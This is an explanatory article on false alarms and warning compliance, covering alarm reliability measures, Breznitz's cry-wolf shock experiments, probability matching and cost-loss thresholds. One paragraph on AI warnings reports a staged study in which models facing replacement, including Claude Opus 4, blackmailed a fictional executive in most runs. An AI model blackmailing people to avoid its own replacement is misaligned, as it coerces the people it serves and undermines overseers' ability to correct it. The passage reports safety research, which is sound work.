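# False alarms and warning compliance: what laboratory experiments show, and whether it applies to warnings about AI

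## Alarms, false alarms and how their reliability is measured

An alarm signals that a dangerous event is under way or about to happen. Smoke detectors, cockpit collision alerts and tornado sirens are all sometimes wrong. When many alarms turn out false, people may respond to them less often or more slowly. Psychologists call this the cry-wolf effect, after the fable, and have studied it in the laboratory since the 1980s.

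About three in four tornado warnings in the United States are false. With one warning in four true, spending half an hour in the basement may still be worthwhile, but a family that has gone down three times for nothing may stay upstairs the next time. Professionals face the same choice. In 2006, controllers at Los Angeles International Airport switched off the sound of a radar system after it gave a false alarm. Two days later, a turboprop taking off from the airport narrowly missed a regional jet, as Cazares (2017) recounts in *The Threat Detection System That Cried Wolf*.

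Researchers have to measure how often an alarm is wrong before they can find out how far people discount it. They use several measures, and their names are easy to mix up.

### Four outcomes, five measures

Every occasion on which an alarm could sound ends in one of four ways. Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015), in *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, lay them out as a two-by-two table:

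| | Event occurs | Event does not occur |
|---|---|---|
| **Warning** | Hit | False alarm |
| **No warning** | Missed event | All clear |

A false alarm is a warning of an event that does not occur, and a missed event is one that occurs without a warning. Counting the cases in each cell gives five measures.

| Measure | Meaning | Calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | How often the dangerous event occurs, with or without an alarm | (hits + missed events) / all occasions |
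| Hit rate | Share of dangerous events that set off the alarm | hits / (hits + missed events) |
| False-alarm rate | Share of safe occasions on which the alarm sounds | false alarms / (false alarms + all clears) |
| Alarm reliability | Share of alarms that are true | hits / (hits + false alarms) |
| False-alarm ratio | Share of alarms that are false | 1 − alarm reliability |

The technical literature calls alarm reliability the positive predictive value, or PPV. The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless cases that trigger an alarm, while the false-alarm ratio is the share of alarms that are false. The two can differ greatly. Cazares gives the example of a hypothetical cargo screener that checks 10,100 items, 100 of which hide explosives. It flags 90 of the dangerous items and 500 of the 10,000 harmless ones, so its false-alarm rate is 5%. But 500 of the 590 alarms the operator sees are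 false, which is a false-alarm ratio of 85%.

Specialists also confuse the two terms. Barnes, Gruntfest and colleagues (2007) reported a "false alarm rate" of 0.76 for US tornado warnings in 2003, but the figure was the false alarm ratio. Their later paper, *False Alarm Rate or False Alarm Ratio?* (2009), corrected the error. It also found that 10 of 26 articles using the terms in American Meteorological Society journals did so inconsistently with the accepted definitions. Both terms are abbreviated as FAR, which adds to the confusion. Cazares uses "false alarm rate" in another sense, to mean the number of false alarms per unit of time, area or distance.

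Weather services have a good reason to report the false-alarm ratio. Computing a false-alarm rate requires a count of all clears, and nobody can count the times a tornado could have formed but didn't. Brooks and Correia (2018), in *Long-Term Performance Metrics for National Weather Service Tornado Warnings*, had to assume that tornadoes make up a tenth of the situations in which forecasters consider a warning, and they call the value arbitrary. The counts that are available also depend on definitions. In 2011, forecasters warned of 70% of US tornadoes before touchdown, or 79% if warnings issued while the tornado was on the ground are included. A warning counts as false if no tornado touches down inside the warned area during the warned period, even if one touches down just outside the area.

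### Why a rare danger produces mostly false alarms

In *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms* (Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek, 2014), for example, participants supervised a simulated chemical plant in which a red light warned of containers of faulty product. The light had a hit rate of 0.8 and a false-alarm rate of 0.4.

Suppose 1,000 containers go by and 50 of them (5%) are faulty. The light turns red for 40 of the faulty containers and stays green for the other 10. It also turns red for 380 of the 950 sound containers and stays green for the other 570. The operator sees 420 red lights, of which 40 are correct, so the reliability of the alarm is 40/420, or about 0.1.

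Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the same result for any base rate *p*:

reliability = 0.8*p* / (0.8*p* + 0.4(1 − *p*))

The numerator is the share of all occasions that end in a hit, and the denominator is that share plus the share that end in a false alarm. When *p* is 1/3, both shares are 0.267, so the reliability is 0.5. When *p* is 0.82, the share is 0.656 for hits and 0.072 for false alarms, so the reliability is 0.9.

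This light is twice as likely to turn red for a faulty container as for a sound one, so a red light doubles the odds of a fault, whatever they were before. Odds of 1 to 19 become 2 to 19, so a fault is still unlikely, while odds of 1 to 2 become even.

Manzey and colleagues used this property to build alarms of very different quality out of one detector, changing nothing but the number of faulty containers:

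| Base rate | Alarm reliability | False-alarm ratio | Share of silences that are safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| 0.18 | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.93 |
| 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.86 |
| 0.54 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.72 |
| 0.81 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.41 |

The last column shows the opposite trend. When faults are rare, a red light is weak evidence of a fault, and a green light almost guarantees that there is none. When faults are common, the operator can trust a red light, but there is a fault more than half the time when the light is green.

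Detectors with false-alarm rates well below 0.4 can also give mostly false alarms when the danger is rare. The cargo screener has a hit rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 5%, so an alarm multiplies the odds of a threat by 18 (0.90 divided by 0.05). That raises the odds from 1:100 to 18:100, a reliability of 15%. For half of its alarms to be true, with the same hit rate, its false-alarm rate would have to drop to 0.9%. In *System Operator Response to Warnings of Danger*, Getty, Swets and colleagues (1995) point out that even very sensitive detectors with very strict triggers will give mostly false warnings if the danger is rare enough. Parasuraman, Hancock and Olofinboba (1997) found the same for cars in *Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems*, because a car is very rarely about to crash. A high false-alarm ratio therefore doesn't prove that the engineering was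 bad or the forecasting careless.

One remedy is to raise the base rate of threats among the items that reach the final alarm. Cazares adds a second, more expensive screener that examines only the 590 items flagged by the cheap one. About 15% of those items are dangerous, compared with 1% of the original items. With a hit rate of 98% and a false-alarm rate of 4%, the second screener gives 108 alarms, of which 88 are true. Reliability rises from 15% to 81%, but two more threats are missed.

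### Moving the trigger

Most alarms have an adjustable trigger level, the amount of evidence at which they sound. Signal detection theory, the usual mathematical treatment, assumes that dangerous situations tend to produce more evidence than safe ones but that the two ranges overlap. The designer has to set the trigger level somewhere in the overlap. Raising it brings fewer false alarms but more missed events, and lowering it does the reverse. Only a better sensor or better science, which shrinks the overlap, can reduce both kinds of error together.

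Wickens and Colcombe (2007) tested two trigger levels for a cockpit alert in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display*. Student pilots kept a simulated aircraft steady while the alert warned them of other planes on a collision course. In each run, 46 of the 80 other planes were on a collision course. At the higher trigger level, the alert missed 10 of them and gave 10 false alarms. At the lower level, it missed 4 and gave 16 false alarms, so the total number of errors stayed at 20.

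Whether it is worth accepting more false alarms to get fewer misses depends on how much harm each error does. Designers typically set the trigger low because they consider a miss worse. *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation* (2025) notes that when a driverless train must detect people on the track, a false alarm may cause only needless braking and a delay. CAWCR, an Australian weather research centre, accepts deliberate over-warning of rare events for similar reasons and gives fog at airports as an example.

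American tornado forecasters, by contrast, seem to have raised their threshold for issuing a warning. After the tornadoes of spring 2011, including the one that struck Joplin, Missouri, there were calls for fewer false alarms. From 2012 the false-alarm ratio fell somewhat, but the share of tornadoes with a warning before touchdown fell much further, from 70% in 2011 to 53% in 2013. Brooks and Correia found no change in forecasters' skill at distinguishing storms that produce tornadoes from those that don't, and conclude that forecasters had begun to require more evidence before issuing a warning. In their model, when the false-alarm ratio is near 75%, reducing it by one percentage point reduces the share of tornadoes warned in advance by about two points.

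Bewley, Brinson and colleagues (2025), in *Independent Evaluation of the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration's National Weather Service*, could not establish the cause, but they consider that explanation consistent with the record. They also report that, since 2011, the service has met its official target for false alarms, a ratio of at most 71%, in nine years out of twelve, but has not met its target for detecting tornadoes in any of them. If false alarms do not discourage people from heeding warnings, the service may have given up a lot of tornado detection for very little benefit.

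### Responding to the alarm and to its silence

Compliance means acting as an alarm advises when it sounds, and reliance means taking no action while it is silent. Someone who leaves the building when the smoke detector goes off is complying with it, and someone who sleeps soundly because it has not gone off is relying on it. Joachim Meyer suggested the distinction after an experiment reported in *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings*, and developed it in *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings*.

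On Meyer's account, false alarms should mainly weaken compliance, and missed events should mainly weaken reliance. An alarm with a low trigger level would then leave people slow to react when it sounds but free to attend to other work while it is silent. The evidence is mixed. Manzey and colleagues saw no obvious spillover between compliance and reliance in their four experiments, but the experiments were not designed to test for it, and they cite other studies in which false alarms also reduced reliance. The cry-wolf effect is mainly about compliance, but studies that measure only responses to alarms may miss part of the harm false alarms do.

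People also have to learn how reliable an alarm is. They act on its perceived reliability, the share of alarms they believe to be true. In the chemical-plant experiment, a buzzer marked every wrong decision during 100 practice trials, and afterwards most participants could estimate the system's errors quite closely. But Trainor and colleagues note that no official channel tells the public that a tornado warning was false, or why, so people have to form their own impression.

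### Warnings about AI, and four views of false alarms

Similar questions now come up about research on artificial intelligence. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a primer from the Washington think tank CSIS, defines an AI system as misaligned when its behaviour diverges from what its developers or users intended. A misalignment demonstration is a published experiment in which a system acts this way, usually in a staged setting. In one well-known example, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, gave 16 models from several developers access to the email of fictional firms. The messages revealed that an executive planned to replace the model and was having an affair. In one version, Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in 96% of runs. The researchers had deliberately closed off the gentler options, presented the work as early warning, and knew of no such case in real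 use at the time. Some people call these findings false alarms because the staged results are far removed from any actual harm, but CSIS argues against dismissing them as "sandbox studies". The label is also awkward because a demonstration, unlike a tornado warning, has no set period after which it can be classified as a hit or a false alarm. A tornado warning covers a stated area and usually expires within an hour or so.

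Researchers disagree about how past false alarms affect people's response to the next alarm. Some think each false alarm makes the next warning less credible, so people respond more weakly to it. Others expect probability matching, in which a person who believes that 30% of alarms are true responds to about 30% of them. A third group thinks people weigh what they would lose by responding against what they would lose by ignoring a true alarm, and then respond to nearly all alarms or nearly none. Several researchers who have looked for the cry-wolf effect among people facing hurricanes, floods and tornadoes believe that false alarms do little harm outside the laboratory.

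## The view that each false alarm costs the next warning credibility

The Israeli psychologist Shlomo Breznitz argued in *Cry Wolf* (1984) that a false alarm reduces people's trust in the next warning. He came to the subject through his research in the 1960s on fear in people waiting for something unpleasant that they could not avoid, such as an electric shock. His 1967 paper on "incubation of threat" examined how the length of the wait and an earlier false alarm affected their fear.

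### Waiting for a shock

Fear during such a wait tends to follow a U-shape. It jumps when people first hear of the threat, eases, and climbs again as the threatened event approaches. In a later experiment, *Termination of a stressful task reduces fear of an approaching shock* (1971), Hess and Breznitz tested 96 recruits who were candidates for pilot training. Each sat in a soundproof room facing a clock, with a heart-rate sensor on one thumb and shock electrodes on the back of the same hand. After two minutes of baseline recording, the recruits learned that a strong shock would come exactly six minutes after a signal.

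Half of the recruits had nothing to do but watch the clock, and their average heart rate followed the expected U-shaped curve. The other half spent a minute and a half of the wait searching a page of random numbers for one particular number, believing that the test counted towards pilot selection. They finished 30 seconds before the shock was due. In those last 30 seconds, heart rate rose in 36 of the 48 idle recruits but in only 8 of the 48 who had just finished the test. Hess and Breznitz suggested that while people are relaxing after one stress, even a danger still ahead seems smaller to them.

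Nobody in this experiment received a false alarm. But a cancelled threat also brings relief, so the result suggests that a calmer heartbeat may not mean people have stopped believing the warnings.

### A threat, a cancellation and a second threat

The false-alarm experiments in the book added a cancellation and a second threat to the wait. The basic procedure had four steps:

1. The experimenter announces an intense electric shock, which the participant cannot avoid, and says when it will come.
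2. The participant watches a clock while instruments record heart rate and skin conductance, which rises as people sweat.
3. The experimenter cancels the shock.
4. The experimenter announces a second threat and takes the same measurements again.

Participants had not felt the shock beforehand, so their fear depended on what the experimenter told them. They also knew exactly when the shock was due. This removed one source of variation, because people who don't know when a danger will come may worry at different moments.

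Breznitz used the term "false alarm effect" for how much weaker the reaction to a second threat is than it would have been if the first had not been cancelled. According to later summaries of the book, a threat raised fear, cancelling it lowered fear, and people who had been through a false alarm reacted less strongly to a further threat. The summaries do not give the size of these effects.

He worked in the laboratory because he considered the phenomenon too complicated to study in its natural setting. His first experiments presented participants with a threat and gave them nothing to do, and later ones added tasks and ways for them to protect themselves. He used a strong threat because he reasoned that the more a situation demands of people, the less their personalities affect how they react. This was a sensible way to test whether the effect exists, but the results are a poor guide to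 how much it varies from person to person, or to what happens with a milder warning, such as a text message about possible flooding.

### What makes the loss larger

From 1972 to 1974 Breznitz wrote a series of research reports, several for the US Army Research Institute, on experiments that varied the pacing of the warnings, the moment of cancellation and the probability of the shock. The moment of cancellation is worth varying because fear follows the U-shaped curve, so it is near its height if the threat is cancelled at the last minute but low if it is cancelled halfway through.

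According to later summaries, Breznitz clearly found that people feared a more probable shock more, and that cancelling it produced a larger false alarm effect. This is what one would expect if the effect is a loss of trust. Suppose a participant is 90% sure that the experimenter is honest, so that shocks come as often as announced, and thinks there is a 10% chance that no shock will ever come. The experimenter announces a shock with a probability of 90% and then cancels it. An honest experimenter would cancel one such shock in ten, while a bluffer would cancel every one, so the participant's trust should drop from 90% to about 47%. The chance the participant gives to a second shock of the same kind should drop from 81% to 43%. If the announced probability was only 30%, an honest experimenter would cancel seven such shocks in ten, so trust should drop only to 86%, and the chance of a second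 shock from 27% to 26%.

However, a threat that causes more fear to begin with leaves more room for fear to fall. A bigger drop in heart rate after a more probable threat could therefore reflect a higher starting point, even if people lost the same share of their trust.

The second finding is that the effect was larger the more the new threat resembled the cancelled one. If the same holds for public warnings, a false tornado warning should reduce the credibility of the next tornado warning more than that of a flood warning from the same office.

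In some experiments, Breznitz also tried to restore credibility by attributing the cancellation to new information that had not been available when he issued the threat. This explanation excused the person who gave the warning, but it did not restore credibility, perhaps because new information could overturn the next warning too.

Brenda Mackie, who has studied bushfire warnings in Australia, advises emergency agencies in her briefing note *False Alarms and Near Misses* that the public's response to another warning will usually not decrease if people understand why a false alarm happened. This only partly conflicts with Breznitz's result, which concerns how frightened people are, while Mackie's advice concerns whether they evacuate or take shelter. A family might take the next warning more calmly and still go down to the basement. Agencies also have a track record, whereas a participant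 who has known the experimenter for half an hour has little to judge by except the failed threat and the excuse for it.

### From an alarm's record to belief in it

Breznitz thought that people's belief in a warning depends on the ratio of recent true alarms to recent false ones. This ratio carries the same information as alarm reliability.

Taken literally, this rule implies that some false alarms reduce credibility more than others. If an alarm has been right three times and wrong once, its next mistake lowers its reliability from 0.75 to 0.60. If it has been right once and wrong three times, the next mistake lowers its reliability from 0.25 to 0.20, a third as much. An alarm that is already wrong most of the time, like American tornado warnings, therefore has little credibility left to lose from one more error. Because the rule covers only recent alarms, mistakes that are old enough should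 stop counting. A true alarm should also restore some belief.

The ratio of true to false alarms cannot fully explain whether people believe a warning, even in Breznitz's own laboratory. His participants had experienced no true alarms, so after one cancellation their record was zero true and one false. If belief had followed that record exactly, a second threat would not have frightened anyone, however little it resembled the first. People evidently arrived with some belief already, based on the electrodes, the clock and the authority of a scientist. A false alarm reduces that initial belief, so the credibility lost depends on how much people trusted the source before it had any record.

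Outside the laboratory, people who act on a false alarm may feel foolish for having believed it and think their preparations were wasted, as Breznitz also noted. Participants wired to a polygraph have made no preparations and face no ridicule from neighbours. The experiments could therefore entirely miss this part of the loss of credibility, which would be greatest among people who had followed the warning's advice.

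### Lost belief, or only less fear?

Breznitz wanted to explain credibility, but he measured fear, using heart rate and sweating. Fear can fall for reasons unrelated to whether people believe the warning.

Relief is one of them, as the recruits showed, but it seems to fade quickly. Hess and Breznitz mention an unpublished thesis in which the stressful task ended 60 seconds before the shock instead of 30. Heart rates dropped, but rose again within the minute. Relief that brief can't easily explain lower fear throughout a second wait of several minutes.

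Familiarity is harder to rule out. The second time someone sits through a countdown, the room and the equipment are no longer new, and the heart may beat more slowly for that reason alone. The probability finding is evidence against this explanation, because people threatened with a likely shock and people threatened with an unlikely one had all sat through one countdown and one cancellation. The similarity finding is weaker evidence, since people also get used to a particular stimulus more than to others.

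People do not always calm down after a warning is cancelled, either. In January 2018 a false alert told people in Hawaii that a ballistic missile was on its way. UC Irvine (2019) reported that many of them remained afraid and anxious for days after being assured that the threat was not real. This is compatible with Breznitz's effect, which concerns the fear a second threat arouses, because someone still shaken by one alert can doubt the next. But a frightening enough false alarm might also make people more sensitive to the next one, and an experiment in which everyone calms down after the cancellation would not reveal this.

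It also matters who is to blame for the false alarm. *Crying Wolf* (Mackie, 2011) describes two versions of the fable. In the one most people know today, the boy lies. In the other, he really sees a wolf, but the villagers scare it off with their noise as they come to help, and when they find nothing they stop believing him. An experimenter who threatens a shock and then withdraws it is much like the lying boy, because he controls whether the shock comes, while a weather forecaster is in the position of the boy who saw a wolf. Participants may have learned that the experimenter bluffs, which is different from learning that a forecaster is sometimes mistaken, and perhaps more damaging.

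The fable's second version also raises a problem for the ratio rule. People decide for themselves what counts as a false alarm, and they may count a warning as false when the danger was real but missed them.

### Fear and protective action

In the basic procedure, participants could not avoid the shock, so they had no decision to make. This made fear simple to measure, but it did not test whether people act on a warning, which is what designers of warnings care about most.

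In later experiments, Breznitz gave participants a way to protect themselves. In one, a series of three warnings, A, B and C, preceded the shock, and participants could take protective action at any time during those three minutes. Breznitz noticed that most of those who acted did so immediately after Warning A began.

He was looking for conditions in which false alarms would affect fear and protective behaviour differently, and he suspected that the relationship between the two depended mainly on when people made their decision. The U-shaped curve suggests why timing would matter. Someone who acts the moment Warning A begins decides before fear has had time to ease off and build up again, so their heart rate two minutes later can't have influenced the choice. In the next experiment he therefore used the instructions to put people under time pressure.

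Psychologists who study fear commonly treat it as three systems: what people say they feel, how their bodies react, and what they do. These often don't match. An office worker who has been through a dozen fire drills may walk down the stairs with a steady pulse, complying fully without fear. A frightened person may freeze, or stay at the window to see whether the danger is real. Even if heart rate measured belief perfectly, a drop in belief would not necessarily change behaviour. If leaving the building takes two minutes, someone who thinks the chance of a fire has gone from 90% to 50% will probably still leave.

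So Breznitz's experiments are good evidence that a false alarm can make the next threat somewhat less frightening. They do not show how many people will ignore it, because a fall in heart rate cannot be converted into a fall in the share of alarms people answer. Measuring that share requires sounding many alarms and counting the responses, as Bliss did with 138 students in *The Cry-Wolf Phenomenon* (1993).

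## The view that people match their response rate to an alarm's reliability

The idea Bliss tested is older than research on alarms. Since the 1950s, psychologists have had people guess, many times in a row, which of two things will happen next, such as which of two lights will come on. The order is random, but one light comes on more often, say 70% of the time. After a while, many people predict that light about 70% of the time and the other about 30%, which is the simplest form of probability matching.

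Matching earns fewer points than always predicting the common light, which is called maximising, even though matching feels sensible. A maximiser is right 70% of the time. A matcher is right 58% of the time, because they correctly predict the common light on 49% of trials (0.7 × 0.7) and the rare light on 9% (0.3 × 0.3).

More generally, suppose the common light comes on with probability *p* and a person predicts it on a share *q* of the trials. If nothing in the sequence helps them guess, then

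share correct = *qp* + (1 − *q*)(1 − *p*) = (1 − *p*) + *q*(2*p* − 1)

When *p* is above one half, the score rises with *q*, so the best choice is *q* = 1. Matching means setting *q* equal to *p*, which gives a score of *p*² + (1 − *p*)². The loss relative to maximising is (1 − *p*)(2*p* − 1), which is 12 percentage points when *p* is 0.7, peaks at 12.5 points when *p* is 0.75, and is zero when *p* is 0.5 or 1. Matching therefore lowers the score fairly little, which may be one reason people keep doing it. Ellerby and Tunney (2017), in *The Effects of Heuristics and Apophenia on Probabilistic Choice*, paid participants two pence for each correct guess about a blue and a yellow bulb. Over 420 trials, a maximiser would earn £5.88 on average, a matcher £4.87 and someone guessing at random £4.20.

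### Why people match

One explanation is that people look for patterns. Few sequences in daily life are truly random, so a participant may suspect that a yellow is due after two blues and try to work out the rule. If there were a rule, finding it would lead to more correct predictions than maximising. In one of the first studies, from 1951, more than half of the participants believed that the random sequence had a pattern. In later experiments, people maximised more when cards or dice made the randomness obvious. There is also some evidence that the search can succeed. Among people who matched during the random first half of a task, those with better working memory were more likely to find a pattern that the experimenters had put in the second half.

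The rival explanation is that matching is a hasty mistake. Koehler and James (2009), in *Probability matching in choice under uncertainty*, describe a version they call expectation matching. People quickly form an expectation for the whole series, such as seven blues in ten, and then make guesses that fit it, without asking whether each guess is the best one. Koehler and James found just as much matching when participants had no sequence to search for patterns. In a later study, they tested how well participants resist a wrong first answer. In the guessing task, 74% of the high scorers maximised, compared with 11% of the low scorers.

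Ellerby and Tunney compared the two explanations. Telling participants that the sequence had no pattern did not make them maximise more, and participants who doubted there was a pattern did not maximise more either. Those who reported relying on strategy rather than intuition did maximise more. This favours the explanation that matching is a hasty mistake, although people's reports of how they made 420 quick choices may not be very accurate.

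Matching is not a fixed habit under either account. In *Probability matching is not the default decision making strategy*, Saldana, Claidière and colleagues (2022) had people choose between shapes on a screen for small sums of money. With two shapes, one of which paid off 70% of the time, 5 of 20 participants were maximising by the last 60 trials, 6 fell between matching and maximising, and 9 were matching or choosing at random. With three shapes, which paid off 70%, 15% and 15% of the time, 12 of 20 maximised and only one matched. Results were similar when new participants did twice as many trials, with 13 of 39 maximising with two shapes and 26 of 39 with three. Guinea baboons working for wheat pellets all ended up maximising, whether they had two shapes or three.

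Saldana and colleagues think people search for patterns while the search is easy and give up when a third option makes it harder. Baboons avoid matching, and people drop it as the task gets more complicated, which would be strange if matching were the effortless response. But the pattern-search explanation doesn't account for Koehler and James's result, and matching may well have more than one cause.

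An alarm usually gives people two options, to respond or not, so it resembles the simple task in which matching is most common. But pilots and plant operators also have other work to do, so they have little attention to spare for working out whether the false alarms follow a rule. Being busy should reduce matching if people match because they are looking for patterns. If they match because they don't stop to think, busy operators should match at least as much as people with nothing else to do.

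### Bliss's experiment

In Bliss's experiment, 138 students from the University of Central Florida alternated between two main tasks from a computerised battery of performance tests while alarms interrupted them. The alarms were true 25%, 50% or 75% of the time. Each had a low, medium or high level of urgency, shown by a green, yellow or red signal and a matching cockpit warning sound. The researchers recorded how many alarms the students answered, how quickly and how accurately. Bliss's dissertation covers three blocks of trials. *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability* (Bliss, Gilson and Deaton, 1995) reports two blocks in which the main task demanded both concentration and hand control.

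The formula for the two lights also works for alarms, with the response rate in place of *q* and alarm reliability in place of *p*. If answering a false alarm and ignoring a true one count as equally bad, and nothing helps people tell the two apart, the three reliabilities give these figures:

| Alarm reliability | Response rate under matching | Correct decisions under matching | Best possible share of correct decisions |
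|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 25% | 62.5% | 75%, by ignoring every alarm |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50%, at any response rate |
| 75% | 75% | 62.5% | 75%, by answering every alarm |

Matching is most wasteful at two of the three reliabilities Bliss tested. Even so, he found that about 90% of the students matched, leaving some alarms unanswered and responding at rates that followed the share of alarms likely to be true. The other 10% or so responded in the extreme, which Manzey and colleagues describe as answering every alarm when 75% were true and none when 25% were. The 90% figure may describe what individual students did, or mainly how their averages came out.

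Taken at face value, this much matching during a demanding task fits better with people acting on a hasty intuition than with people searching for patterns.

### More responses than matching predicts

Manzey and colleagues note that Bliss and his co-authors also reported some "over responding", meaning that the students answered more alarms than the alarms' reliability would suggest.

A later experiment found a much higher response rate than matching predicts. In *Effects of Workload and Likelihood Information on Human Response to Alarm Signals*, Bustamante and Bliss (2005) had 30 students track a target and manage a set of pumps on one screen while a second screen warned of engine trouble. Each half-hour session had 100 alarms, and the experimenter told the students beforehand that 18 would be true. Matching would mean answering about 18% of the alarms, but the students answered 54%.

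In another session, the same students used a system with yellow alarms, which were true 5% of the time, and red alarms, which were true 88% of the time. They answered 80% of the true alarms, most of which were red, and 27% of the false ones, nearly all of which were yellow. These figures imply that they answered about 25% of the yellow alarms and 96% of the red ones. The response rate rose with reliability, as the matching view predicts, but it was higher than predicted for both colors, and about five times the predicted rate for yellow alarms.

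The scoring probably explains part of this. To answer an alarm, students pressed a key that brought up the engine's oil temperature and pressure, then decided whether to intervene. They lost one point for checking a false alarm and three for ignoring a true one, and correct decisions after checking earned some points back. Under these rules, checking every alarm earned more on the engine task than ignoring every alarm, even when only 18% were true. The 54% therefore shows that people will answer far more alarms than the record alone would suggest when the penalty for checking is small and the penalty for a miss is large. It does not show that people match badly when a response commits them to something.

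### Urgency and workload

If people strictly matched their response rate to an alarm's reliability, only perceived reliability would affect how often they respond. They would respond to a red light no more often than to a green one unless they thought the red one was more reliable, and busy people would respond as often as idle people.

Bliss found that the urgency of the alarm and the difficulty of the main task each had a modest effect on how often, how fast and how accurately the students responded. The urgency effect is fairly easy to reconcile with matching, because people may assume that an alarm with a red light and a harsh sound is more likely to be true. Urgency also seems to matter less than reliability. Bustamante and Bliss cite a 1999 study of auditory warnings in which the effect of reliability overshadowed that of perceived urgency.

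Workload is harder to reconcile with the matching view. Bustamante and Bliss varied it within each session. For the first and last seven and a half minutes, the students tracked the target by hand while pumps failed at random. In between, an autopilot did the tracking and the pumps worked. Averaged over both alarm systems, the students answered 51% of alarms in the quiet period and 40% in the busy ones. The alarms were no less reliable in the busy periods, but the students had less time to look. This 11-point drop is still small beside the 50-point difference that matching predicts between alarms that are true 25% and 75% of the time, so a defender of the view can treat workload as a correction to the main rule.

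### From a record to a prediction

The matching view gives a way to calculate how many alarms people will ignore as they lose belief in them, which Breznitz's account does not. If people have learned an alarm's record correctly, an engineer can predict how often they will respond from its reliability alone.

If people match their response rate to an alarm's reliability and can't tell true alarms from false ones, the share of dangers they act on is the alarm's hit rate multiplied by its reliability. Cazares's hypothetical cargo screener flags 90 of 100 hidden explosives, but only about 15% of its alarms are true. An operator who matched would open about 15% of the flagged items, find about 14 of the explosives, and let the other 76 flagged explosives through.

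The same calculation can show whether lowering an alarm's trigger level is worthwhile. In Wickens and Colcombe's cockpit experiment, the alarm caught 36 of 46 planes on a collision course at the higher level, with 10 false alarms, and 42 at the lower level, with 16 false alarms. Pilots who matched their response rate to the alarm's reliability would respond to 78% of alerts at the higher level, acting on about 28 of the dangerous planes, and to 72% at the lower level, acting on about 30. If they still responded to 78% at the lower level, they would act on about 33, so the drop in their response rate would cancel about half of the gain from lowering the trigger.

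If people match their response rate to a warning's reliability, more cautious tornado warnings would barely change the share of tornadoes for which people act on an advance warning. In 2011, forecasters warned of 70% of tornadoes before touchdown, and roughly a quarter of warnings were true, so a public that matched would have acted on advance warnings of 17.5% of tornadoes (0.70 × 0.25). Brooks and Correia estimate that cutting the false-alarm ratio by one percentage point lowers detection by about two points, which would bring the share to 17.7% (0.68 × 0.26).

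Testing whether people match their response rate to an alarm's perceived reliability requires measuring that perception separately from behaviour. Someone who answers 40% of alarms when 25% are true may be over-responding, or may be matching a mistaken belief that 40% are true. If researchers infer the belief from the response rate, any result will fit the matching view. People form these beliefs from what others tell them as well as from experience, and Bliss later tried to use hearsay to raise response rates.

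### What the design leaves open

With only three levels of reliability, a response rate that rises from 25% to 75% along with reliability is consistent with matching, but also with other rules under which people respond more to better alarms. The middle condition is the most informative, because a matcher answers half the alarms there, while an all-or-none responder answers nearly all or nearly none. Many real alarms have very low reliability, which makes the two strategies hard to tell apart. If 5% of alarms are true, someone who answers one in twenty could be matching or could have nearly stopped responding.

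The participants were students, and a wrong decision harmed nobody. Ellerby and Tunney report that several studies of guessing found less matching when correct answers earned larger payments. In some very long guessing tasks, of up to 1,000 trials, people eventually came close to maximising. Bliss's 90% could therefore be too high for professionals who have worked with an alarm for years and whose lives depend on it, because they may have settled into answering every alarm or none.

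The experiment also differs from public warnings in how often people hear an alarm. A student who hears many alarms in one session can learn how often they are true and respond to only some of them. A family that hears a tornado siren once a year either shelters or doesn't. For public warnings, a 25% response rate means either that the same household shelters about one time in four over many years, or that about a quarter of households shelter each time. Bliss's experiment did not test either pattern.

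Some driving research doesn't show the expected link between reliability and response. *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?* reports an experiment on spotting hazards in moving road scenes, in which participants ignored the warning sounds whether or not they were highly reliable. It also cites two simulator studies in which drivers complied with collision warnings at similar rates despite different false-alarm rates. People may match their response rate to an alarm's reliability when they have no other information. Drivers can see the road for themselves, whereas Bliss's students may have had only the alarm's record to judge by.

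The response rate that matching predicts also doesn't depend on what responding involves or how much harm ignoring a true alarm would do. If an alarm is right 25% of the time, the predicted rate is 25%, whether people have to press a key or evacuate a hospital, and whether ignoring a true alarm would spoil a batch of chemicals or kill someone.

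## The view that people weigh the cost of responding against the cost of a miss

Some researchers treat responding to a warning as a decision under uncertainty. They expect people to compare the effort and harm of responding with what they would lose by ignoring a true alarm. If an alarm is right 25% of the time, pressing a key to check it is usually worthwhile, but evacuating a hospital may not be, since moving patients can itself harm them.

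Sorkin and Woods's *Systems with Human Monitors* (1985) analysed automated factories, flight decks and power-plant control rooms, where a machine monitors the process and alerts a person, who must decide what to do. Meyer later worked out what a rational person would do there when the alarm sounds and when it is silent.

### The response threshold

Suppose that responding costs *C*, whether or not the alarm is true, and completely prevents a loss of *L*. If a share *r* of alarms is true, ignoring an alarm costs *rL* on average. Responding is the better choice when *C* is less than *rL*, which means when

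*r* > *C*/*L*

The ratio *C*/*L* is the response threshold, the lowest alarm reliability at which responding is worth its cost. If the loss is 20, the threshold is 5% when responding costs 1 and 50% when it costs 10.

Now take an alarm that sounds 100 times and is right 25 times:

| | Cheap response (*C* = 1, *L* = 20) | Costly response (*C* = 10, *L* = 20) |
|---|---|---|
| Response threshold | 5% | 50% |
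| Total cost of answering every alarm | 100 | 1,000 |
| Total cost of ignoring every alarm | 500 | 500 |
| Average cost of answering 25 alarms at random | 400 | 625 |

Ignoring this alarm costs five times as much as heeding it when the response is cheap, but half as much when the response is expensive. Whether ignoring it is reckless or sensible therefore depends on the cost of responding as well as on the alarm's record of false alarms.

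The same trade-off determines how many false alarms people can heed for each true one without losing overall. Heeding a true alarm saves *L* − *C*, and heeding a false one wastes *C*. With the cheap response, a true alarm saves 19 and a false one wastes 1, so people come out ahead if there are fewer than 19 false alarms for every true one. With the costly response, they can heed at most one false alarm per true one without losing overall. American tornado warnings produce about three false alarms for every true one, so sheltering makes sense for anyone who thinks the harm it would prevent in a tornado is more than four times the burden of taking shelter.

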